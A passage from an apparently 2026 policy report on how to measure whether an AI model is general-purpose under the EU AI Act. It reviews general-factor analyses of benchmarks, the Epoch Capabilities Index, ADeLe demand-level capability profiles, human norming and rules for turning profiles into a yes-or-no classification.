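- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five core benchmarks.

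| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and some counted only the variance that tests share. Still, the correlations are far stronger than the average correlation of 0.185 between cognitive tasks in animals. Nobody seriously disputes that language models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

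### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and Epoch AI, a research group, uses this pattern to put models on a single scale. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, correlated at 0.79. Benchmarks in different categories correlated at 0.68, so a maths test and a coding test tend to rank models similarly.

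The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would reward whoever took the easy ones. The index instead estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, using a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

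A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rises from 25 to 72 percent. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, it rises only from 39 to 59 percent.

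The comparison is possible because different models share some tests. If one model was tested on A and B and another on B and C, their results on B link the difficulty of A to that of C. Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary unit by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They chose a single number for simplicity, though they acknowledge that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities. The formula worked fairly well, explaining an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

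### What the main dimension leaves out

Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that required understanding images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a more varied set of benchmarks and found that the first component captured about half the variance in scores. A second component, barely larger than chance would produce, was higher for models that were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced maths. The five models highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

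Claude's advantage in software engineering has lasted, which makes the borderline component harder to dismiss. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI compared each model's general index with versions that use only software or maths benchmarks. Claude models from most generations did better at software than their general scores implied. Their weakness at maths may be shrinking, since the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

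These domain scores can easily mislead anyone comparing progress between fields, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. A model that scores 160 in maths and 155 overall is better at maths than other models with the same overall score, but this does not mean that AI has improved faster in maths than in other domains.

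Krakauer also examined what remained after removing the first component from five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations were now negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but simple arithmetic would produce much the same average. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so the first component was close to each model's average score. Once that average is gone, a model that is above it on one test has to be below it on another. If the remainders vary equally, the correlations between *k* tests must average

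−1 / (k − 1)

which is −0.25 for five tests. The negative average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off.

The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated at 0.59 with difficult science questions, and school arithmetic at 0.53 with short programming problems, so multi-step reasoning and routine execution may be partly separate abilities. But with only 19 models, Krakauer's comparison with random data did not support a second component.

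The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the first component's share, from 92 percent among seven models released up to March 2024 to 77 percent among seven released in the next six months. Krakauer suggests that laboratories had begun to specialise. That may be right, but the later models were also closer in ability. Their average score had risen from 59 to 80 percent, which left less room for them to differ, and correlations are lower among subjects of similar ability, as when researchers compare only the more capable primates.

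### A European proposal based on principal components

Another external study for the JRC would give the first component a legal use. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, want to find the models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced, the condition for the AI Act's upper tier. They propose the following steps:

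1. Test many models on the same benchmarks.
2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread.
3. Run a principal component analysis and keep the weights of the first component.
4. Use the weights to calculate a score for any new model.
5. Compare that score with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator.

For a demonstration they ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The result was

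score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

with each result entered as a fraction between 0 and 1. GPT-4o, the illustrative reference model, got 73.5, 43.9, 47.6 and 90.2 percent, which gives about 0.99. Any model at or above that score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

The calculation takes few resources and very little statistics, and it is easy to check. After standardisation, the four benchmarks had almost equal weights, 23 to 26 percent each, so Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a simple average to give nearly the same ranking. They offer an equal-weight version as an alternative that more people would understand.

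A weighted total lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose a model specialised in maths and code scores 100 percent on MATH and HumanEval, but only 41 percent on MMLU-Pro and 28 percent on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25 percent. The formula gives this model 1.01, slightly more than GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest screening tests that would exclude it. To save money, they would first drop any model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, and then any that scores below 40 percent on GPQA and 45 percent on MATH. These minimum scores do more to ensure breadth than the principal component does.

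Hobbhahn and colleagues call the method robust. When they left out one benchmark at a time, about 96 percent of pairs of models stayed in the same order. But a threshold depends on the order of models near the line, where small errors matter more. If each benchmark result has a typical random error of 2.5 percentage points, the error in the total is about 0.13. That is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and the nearest model above it (0.12) or below it (0.05).

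The demonstration also contains larger mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its text limit before giving an answer. This is Macphail's problem again, since a contextual variable, the text limit, made a capable subject look incapable. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as scoring 73 percent on the hardest maths problems, well above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing values statistically, which may explain that figure. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

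They recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. By July 2025 they already thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Developers could make their models underperform on purpose, though a poor published score would hurt the developer's reputation. If the regulator's own result was substantially better, it would be used instead.

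Even a perfect version would not identify general-purpose models, because it measures how high a model's capabilities reach and not how widely they spread.

### Models are not independent subjects

AI models often violate the usual assumption in factor analysis that each subject adds separate information. Developers build hundreds of variants from one base model, merge existing models, and train small models on the answers of large ones. Krakauer points out that even models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

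Ilić and Gignac tried to account for near-duplicate models. They removed models with nearly identical results, then compared names and parameter counts to find other closely related models. Samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models gave very similar results, so near-duplicates probably did not create the general factor. However, two models with quite different names can still be derived from the same base model.

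A standard formula from survey research shows how much this could matter:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the size of each family, and *r* is how similar the members of a family are, from 0 to 1. If 600 models come from 20 families of 30, with a similarity of 0.8, they provide about as much information as 25 independent models. A researcher who treats them as 600 independent models will be far too confident about the exact size of the factor.

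Shared ancestry can also produce the factor itself. When a base model has good training data, all the models derived from it inherit its strengths and score well across the battery. The correlations are real, but they may reflect the quality of a few base models rather than how abilities are related within a model.

Leaked test questions are a further difficulty, with no close parallel in animal research. Epoch AI warns that models may have seen benchmark questions, or very similar ones, during training. If only one test leaks, its correlations with the others weaken, because prior exposure raises some models' scores on that test alone. If certain developers train heavily on material resembling every popular benchmark, their models' scores will rise on all of them together, and a factor analysis will treat this as general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight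 models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do.

### The missing narrow models

Regulators want to know where narrow models end and general ones begin, but these samples consist almost entirely of language models, and none includes the weather-forecasting model. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 percent after adjustment. Weather-forecasting models and chess engines will never qualify because they cannot read the benchmark questions.

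Giving the same tests to narrow models as well would not help. Suppose half the sample consists of chatbots that average 60 percent on each of five tests, with a standard deviation of 10, and that their scores on different tests are uncorrelated. The other half consists of forecasting models and chess engines that score zero on everything. Across the whole sample, any two tests will correlate at 0.95, and the first component will explain 96 percent of the variance, but only because it separates models that accept text from models that don't.

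The opposite result is just as easy to produce. If five specialist models each score 100 on a different one of five tasks, including weather forecasting and chess, and zero on the rest, every correlation between tasks will be −0.25 and no general factor will appear. Adding chatbots with middling scores on every task would change the correlations, even though the specialists would be just as narrow as before.

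Nobody has a principled way to decide which AI models belong in a representative sample, because AI has no equivalent of the species that biologists count. A company may release a thousand variants of one chatbot and a single weather model, with no standard for how many of each to include.

### Scale, progress or a real ability

Newer and larger models do better on most benchmarks, which alone would make scores correlate. Krakauer tested the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysing how far each model scored above or below that line. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so general improvement over time explains some of the factor but far from all of it. Removing the trend does not remove the effect of scale, however, because companies release small and large models in the same month.

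Kearns's evidence doesn't fully support the claim that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". Parameter count accounted for 47 percent of the variation in the dominant factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people. However, parameter count is only part of scale, so a better measure might explain more.

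Kearns then built a statistical model that included parameter count and accounted for scores flattening out near 0 and 100 percent. The dominant factor split into three factors, which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. But a version without parameter count gave almost the same result, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. Most of the change therefore came from how the model treated the scores, so the split is poor evidence that the original factor was really model size.

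Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for any common factor that remains after researchers account for date and scale. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

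Claude's uneven profile slightly favours the contingent explanation, because it is strong at coding but not equally strong at maths. A better test would check whether models with high general scores also do well on an unusual task that no developer had trained for. This resembles the transfer test for animals, but it is hard to run because outsiders don't know what was in the training data and so cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

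The cause may not matter for the European definition, because a model that competently performs a wide range of tasks displays generality whether it has one deep ability or forty that were developed separately. The cause matters a great deal if officials want to use a score on tested tasks to predict performance on untested ones. If the abilities were developed separately, a high average would be weak evidence of how the model would perform on a kind of task that no developer had worked on.

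### Whether human tests measure the same thing in models

Ilić and Gignac used a standard theory of human intelligence to sort their tests into four abilities, including fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but the scores did not fit this grouping. They classed HellaSwag, in which a model must identify the most plausible continuation of a short scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. Its scores correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, but at 0.85 with questions on law, ethics and philosophy and at 0.95 with a reading test. By the usual standards for convergent and discriminant validity, HellaSwag looks more like a test of reading or knowledge.

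They accept that their reasoning tests were not very good, and doubt that the general factor measures intelligence at all. It may instead measure *achievement*, meaning skills acquired by training on similar material. They mention an old objection that Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was built to answer that kind of question, so its win was not evidence that it could reason about other kinds.

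Kearns goes further and argues that researchers should look for whatever structure the models' own scores contain instead of applying whole theories of human ability to them, because people have no equivalent of leaked training data or of predictable gains from size. This avoids imposing human categories on the models, but somebody still has to name the resulting factors. Kearns interprets one in human terms, linking it to "semantic intuition" because it has high weights on tasks such as spotting sarcasm.

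*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) added groups of people to the index as test-takers, so that they could be compared directly with models. The skilled generalists scored 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the best model scored 95 percent. Yet most people find visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy, while many models struggle with them. Measurement invariance between people and models therefore fails on a single scale of difficulty, because no such scale can fit both patterns.

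The Lab used four dimensions: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, performance on long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. By September 2026, models had surpassed every human group on science, but experts still led on fluid intelligence. These results depend on strong assumptions. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the method did not produce a single set of dimensions until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

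A regulator could fairly argue that a model's inner workings don't matter for tests that closely resemble real work. The law does not compare models with people, so a model that writes sound contracts is competent at writing contracts. This argument is less convincing for puzzles used only as signs of some broader ability, because the link between the puzzle and the ability comes from research on people.

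Invariance can also fail between two AI models, for example if one has memorised part of a test that the other has to work out. Krakauer adds that many newer models normally use tools such as search engines and code interpreters, and compares testing them without tools to forbidding a literate person to write anything down. Models with equal scores on such a test could have very different abilities in normal use.

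### Ranking similar models

Despite these problems, the general factor works well for ranking language models that can all take the same kinds of test. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the Epoch index with a measure built from different benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the scores correlated at 0.95 and the rankings at 0.97. Some of this agreement comes from including models of very different ages, which almost any benchmark would put in the right order. Even so, a company choosing between two chatbots with clearly different scores can expect the higher-scoring one to be better at most text tasks.

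The distances between scores are less certain than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. A rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140, even though the scale treats them as equal. An official who set a limit of 145 could not justify it by pointing to a natural gap in ability there.

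A score also does not measure how broad a model's competence is. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

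## Measuring one model's capability profile

A *capability profile* scores a model separately on each ability, so it can show that the model is a specialist when an overall score would not. Burden and colleagues propose using such a profile to decide whether a model is general-purpose under Article 3(63). They count abilities instead of tasks, which are hard to count. For example, translating into Hungarian and translating into Finnish both draw mostly on the same ability to understand and produce language.

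The measuring procedure comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). All four JRC authors also worked on that paper, so their recommendation of the procedure is not independent. One of them, Hernández-Orallo, sits on the AI Office's scientific panel.

### From human abilities to four domains

Burden and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from factor analysis of test scores. It has a general factor at the top, ten broad abilities such as short-term memory and visual processing in the middle, and more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom. They use the theory only as inspiration because it describes people. They also mention critics who think it relies too heavily on factor analysis or neglects creativity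 and practical problem solving.

The next step is a list of 14 abilities that Tolan and colleagues published in 2021 for a study of AI at work. The list draws on research into human intelligence, animal cognition and AI, as Zhou and colleagues explain in the supplement to a later version of their paper. Testing all 14 would be a lot of work for developers, so Burden and colleagues keep four domains:

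- Attention and search: focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria.
- Comprehension and compositional expression: understanding language or other meaningful content, and expressing ideas.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and learning from instructions.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers and rules to reach new conclusions.

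The ten abilities they leave out are memory, planning, communication, navigation, social reasoning, emotional self-control, awareness of one's own knowledge, vision, hearing and sensorimotor skill. They consider the four they include a minimum for any general-purpose model, but accept that "a different selection may be defensible". They explain only the omission of sensorimotor skill, which they leave out because many demanding tasks don't require a body.

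That is reasonable for chatbots but awkward for a robot controller that can cook, weld and fold laundry, which would get no direct credit for its dexterity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensory and motor skill half the weight in its generality score, because the body is central to human thinking. A chatbot with full marks for language, vision, numbers and reasoning but none for movement would score only 0.5 out of 1 on that measure, yet it could get top marks in all four JRC domains.

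Leaving out planning matters more for today's models, because AI agents have to choose and order many steps. Burden and colleagues reply that testing whether a model completes tasks also shows whether it can use its abilities to reach a goal. But the tests they recommend are mostly questions whose answers software can check. A model that answers hard questions but loses track of a ten-step job could have the same profile as one that finishes the job. The four domains also don't distinguish a model that can follow a negotiation from one that misreads everyone's intentions.

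### How ADeLe measures an ability

The ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") procedure of Zhou and colleagues rates each test item by how much of each of several abilities it requires. This amount is the item's *demand level* for that ability. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may have a demand level of 4 for social reasoning and 0 for arithmetic.

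1. Experts write a rubric for each ability. It describes levels from 0 (none required) to 5 or more, with example items for each level.
2. A language model reads each test item and assigns it a level on every rubric. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o.
3. The tester gives the items to the model under test and records which answers are right.
4. For each ability and level, the tester drops any item that demands a higher level of something else.
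5. The tester plots the success rate against the demand level and fits a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

In a hypothetical test of logical reasoning, many level 3 items also require level 4 legal knowledge. The tester drops these items because a model might fail them for lack of legal knowledge rather than lack of reasoning ability.

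| Logic demand | Items at this level | Items kept | Correct answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 2 | 120 | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| 3 | 200 | 120 | 78 | 65% |
| 4 | 150 | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 7 | 14% |

The curve crosses 50 percent halfway between levels 3 and 4, so the model's ability is 3.5. Its overall accuracy on the items kept is 53 percent. If the tester tripled the number of level 5 items and the model still got 14 percent of them right, its accuracy would fall to 44 percent, but its ability would stay at 3.5. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, the ability score should not change with the mix of easy and hard questions.

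Unlike a score on a general factor, this ability score doesn't depend on which other models are tested, so a tester could calculate it even if only one model existed.

Dropping items only partly isolates an ability. An item that demands level 4 in both logic and law stays in the logic analysis, because its law demand does not exceed its logic demand. A model that knows no law would fail the item and look worse at logic than it is. Using only items that demand a single ability would avoid this, but Zhou and colleagues found very few such items.

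### The battery and its labels

The full battery has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. It covers 18 scales: eleven for cognitive abilities, five for areas of knowledge, and two for other sources of difficulty. The last two measure how unusual an item is, since a model may have memorised common ones, and how long a competent person would need to answer it, since a question with ten easy sums is more likely to produce an error than a question with one. The JRC's four domains use six of the 18 scales, because two domains use two each. They use none of the knowledge scales, although small models fall behind large ones most clearly in knowledge.

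Dropping items can still leave the tester with many. When measuring Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues kept 3,785 of the 16,108 items and found an ability of 4.3.

In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) show why a benchmark's label can mislead. One mid-sized reasoning model scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 13.3 percent on the hard part of OlymMATH (competition problems), although both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands about level 2, while the OlymMATH items demand around level 4 or 5. The two scores are therefore compatible, and neither alone would have shown how well the model reasons.

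All this depends on GPT-4o assigning sensible levels. Zhou and colleagues had people rate 900 items, discuss large disagreements and settle on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Burden and colleagues describe this as independent validation, but all five raters co-wrote the paper, so they knew what the rubrics were supposed to mean, which an outside rater might not.

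In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) wrote their own rubrics and had two models from different companies apply them. The two models' ratings for "attention and inhibitory control" were almost unrelated, with a correlation of at most 0.09, so the researchers dropped that ability. Attention is one of the JRC's four domains, and the finding suggests that a regulator should check the attention ratings with a second annotator before relying on them. It doesn't refute the earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, because the rubrics were different and the index they used can be high when two raters give similar levels but rank the items differently.

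### How well demand levels predict success

If the demand levels capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models. For each, they trained a simple program to predict success on an item from its demand levels and how easily its answer could be guessed. They compared this program with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the question's wording, and with a program that used only a numerical summary of that wording.

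AUROC measures how well the predictor does. It is the probability that the predictor rated a random item the model got right as more likely to succeed than a random item it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Predictor | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
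| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The last column is the most relevant to Article 3(63), since nobody can test a model on every task it might do. A figure of 0.75 is useful but still means many wrong predictions. The figure was lower for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of hard items, since o1 got 84 percent of the battery right.

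Some descriptions overstate these results. Burden and colleagues write that ADeLe "routinely" reached 0.85 or higher, but it did so for only five of the 15 models, even on familiar tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88 percent on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions.

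These predictions also don't use the ability scores in the capability profile. The program learns from the item's demand levels and the model's past answers. The results are therefore good evidence that the demand levels are meaningful, but less direct evidence that a profile with one number per ability summarises a model well. A regulator would want predictions made from the profile alone.

The battery is also becoming dated. Zhou and colleagues collected the benchmarks in 2024 and found few good items at level 5. They assume that every model fails at level 20, which prevents an unrealistic fit from producing an unbounded ability score, so any score above 5 is partly an extrapolation. They propose adding a second rubric for levels 5 to 10. The shortage of hard items matters more for comparing the best models than for deciding whether a model is general at all, because the battery has more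 items at modest ability levels.

### Relating the levels to people

An ability score of 3.5 means little to a court, so Burden and colleagues suggest *human norming*, which links each level to the share of people who can solve an item at that level. About one person in 10^*l* should succeed at level *l*, which is one in ten at level 1, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5.

Testing items at the lower levels would take only dozens of people per item, whom researchers could recruit online. At level 5, a sample of 100,000 people would produce one success on average, with a 37 percent chance of none. A 95 percent chance of at least one success would require about 300,000 people for a single item. Burden and colleagues suggest measuring items of middling difficulty and extrapolating, or giving the hardest items to experts. Testing experts can show that somebody can solve an item,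 but not how rare such people are in the general population.

Multiple-choice questions cause trouble much earlier. If an item has four options, a quarter of people will get it right by guessing, however hard it is. If testers applied the norm literally, every such item would fall below level 1. They could correct for guessing, as researchers do with apes, but they would need enormous samples. If one person in a thousand knows the answer and everyone else guesses, 25.075 percent will be right instead of 25 percent. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than a million people. Human norming would therefore work much better with open questions.

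The numbers also depend on who takes the test. Burden and colleagues note that advanced science items may need an educated sample, while a broad sample suits everyday language. But level 3 would then mean one in a thousand scientists in one domain and one in a thousand adults in another, which undermines comparisons between domains.

The levels are currently based on judgement. Zhou and colleagues wrote the rubrics with a different rule of thumb in mind, one person in 10^(*l* − 1), which makes level 4 one in a thousand instead of one in ten thousand. Until someone collects the human data, an official can use a profile to see that a model does better at one level than another, but should not convert its scores into percentages of the population.

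### Which models can take the tests

Under the JRC proposal, testers should use the kind of input and output the developer built the model for. A voice assistant, for example, could show its reasoning in speech, and competence in one format would be enough. The published test battery contains only text, so somebody would have to adapt it before using it to test models in speech or images.

The tests apply only to models that can take instructions for flexible tasks. This would exclude the weather-forecasting model and a plain transcriber, which a general factor had no sensible way to handle. Instructions need not be text, and a few worked examples also count. A protein model that continues a pattern after seeing several sequences may or may not qualify, since its developer could say either that it follows examples or that it merely completes strings.

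Burden and colleagues also want testers to decide in advance which tools a model may use, test every model under the same conditions, watch for leaked questions, and check that small changes in wording don't alter the result.

### A profile for workplace tasks

In an August 2026 study, Prunty and colleagues examined which jobs suit which AI systems. Their results also show what a capability profile looks like when it includes planning and social reasoning. They began with 18 abilities, dropped two on which the annotators disagreed, and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because some abilities nearly always appeared together in the same test items. They tested six systems from Google and OpenAI with a battery of 19,535 items.

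| Dimension | Average score | Accuracy on items that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.59 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.23 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 57% |
| Object permanence (tracking unseen objects) | 0.29 | 46% |

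The scores differ far more than the accuracies. Nearly every item requires both general knowledge and planning, so accuracy on the two groups of items is almost the same. Prunty and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all of an item's demands at once, instead of dropping items as ADeLe does. They used the pattern of successes and failures to estimate which ability was lacking, and assumed that the largest shortfall has the most influence on whether a system fails.

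This method uses more of the data, but the profile then depends on that assumption. The researchers checked the method on 20 simulated systems and recovered their abilities fairly well, but the simulations were built on the same assumption. The three lowest scores were also the hardest to separate from other abilities. The scores are therefore better evidence that these systems struggled with planning and reasoning about objects as a group than that object permanence was their single worst ability.

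Some of the weakness was already shrinking. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six models, scored 4.25 on planning, while the next best scored 2.37. Three of the others were small models that companies sell for their low cost, so the averages are a poor guide to how well leading systems perform.

The study still exposes a gap in the JRC's four domains, which include neither social cognition, one of the systems' strengths, nor planning, one of their weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues also had 410 employees divide points among the abilities that mattered for their main activities, and planning was among the most important in nearly every activity. Because workers in very different jobs say they need planning, there is a strong reason to include it in a test of whether a model can do a wide range of tasks.

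### Measuring models against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started from sixteen broad human abilities and removed six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They score each of their ten domains out of 10 points.

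| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 was clearly a general-purpose model by the EU's definition, yet it scored zero in four of the ten domains. A regulator could therefore use these domains, but not the requirement that a model do well in all of them.

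Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that cannot store anything new loses only 10 points, the same as one that is slow, although being unable to remember could impair its work in many other areas. The objection is fair for a definition of AGI but weaker for Article 3(63), because a chatbot can do many kinds of work within one conversation.

One strength of the ten domains is that psychologists drew up the underlying list before the arguments about AI began. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, fixing domains in advance prevents a system from passing on a favourable subset alone. The JRC's four domains are less protected because Burden and colleagues chose them from a longer list after ability scores for chatbots were available. Nothing suggests that they chose the domains to produce a particular result,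 but a developer who disliked the outcome could challenge it on these grounds.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In the third approach, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would compare a system's results in each faculty with those of a demographically representative sample of people.

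Such a sample avoids the hardest part of the JRC's norming, which is finding the one person in 100,000 who can solve an item. A few hundred people are enough to show whether a system does better than the typical adult, but the comparison is not very informative for systems that outperform nearly everyone in the sample. Many of the framework's tests also did not exist when it was published, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build them.

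### Disagreements about the domains

The four methods overlap most on language and reasoning. They differ on several abilities that could affect whether a model looks general:

| Ability | Burden and colleagues | Prunty and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Left out | One dimension | No separate domain | Within executive functions |
| Social reasoning | Left out | One dimension | No separate domain | One faculty |
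| Memory | Left out | Two dimensions | Three domains | One faculty |
| Vision and hearing | Left out | No separate dimension | Two domains | Within perception |
| Speed | Left out | No separate dimension | One domain | No separate faculty |

Some of this reflects a disagreement about whether categories of human ability suit AI systems. Zhou and colleagues think that working memory and processing speed, though useful for describing people, reveal little about AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities a fifth of their total score. Zhou and colleagues have the better case on speed, because a computer's speed depends partly on how much hardware its owner rents. Memory is harder to dismiss, because a system that forgets a client's instructions will fail at real work, whatever the cause of the forgetting.

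The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then test how well those abilities predict performance and keep the useful ones. The evidence is mixed. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported that six scales chosen for their predictive value did about as well as the full set, but in the *Nature* version they report that no subset or rival list predicted or explained performance nearly as well as the full set.

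If two abilities always rise together in today's models, a researcher can drop either one and still predict scores, but a legislator needs to keep both because the next model may have only one of them. Suppose a model scores 4 in each of the JRC's four domains but 1 in planning and social reasoning. Its profile looks balanced if the tester measures only the JRC's domains, but lopsided if the tester adds the other two.

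## Turning a capability profile into a yes-or-no classification

A provider has to know whether its model is general-purpose, and four separate scores don't give a yes-or-no answer. Burden and colleagues suggest that an official could either average the scores and compare the result with a threshold, or count how many domains reach a threshold.

### Three averages and a count

The averages differ in how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. For *n* domain scores, s₁ to sₙ:

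arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The counting rule has two settings, a threshold *t* and a number of domains *N*:

general-purpose if at least N of the n scores are t or higher

Three invented profiles show how the rules can disagree. The last column uses a threshold of 2.

| Profile | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Domains at 2 or higher |
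|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist: 6, 1, 1, 1 | 2.25 | 1.57 | 1.26 | 1 |
| Even model: 2.25 in all four | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
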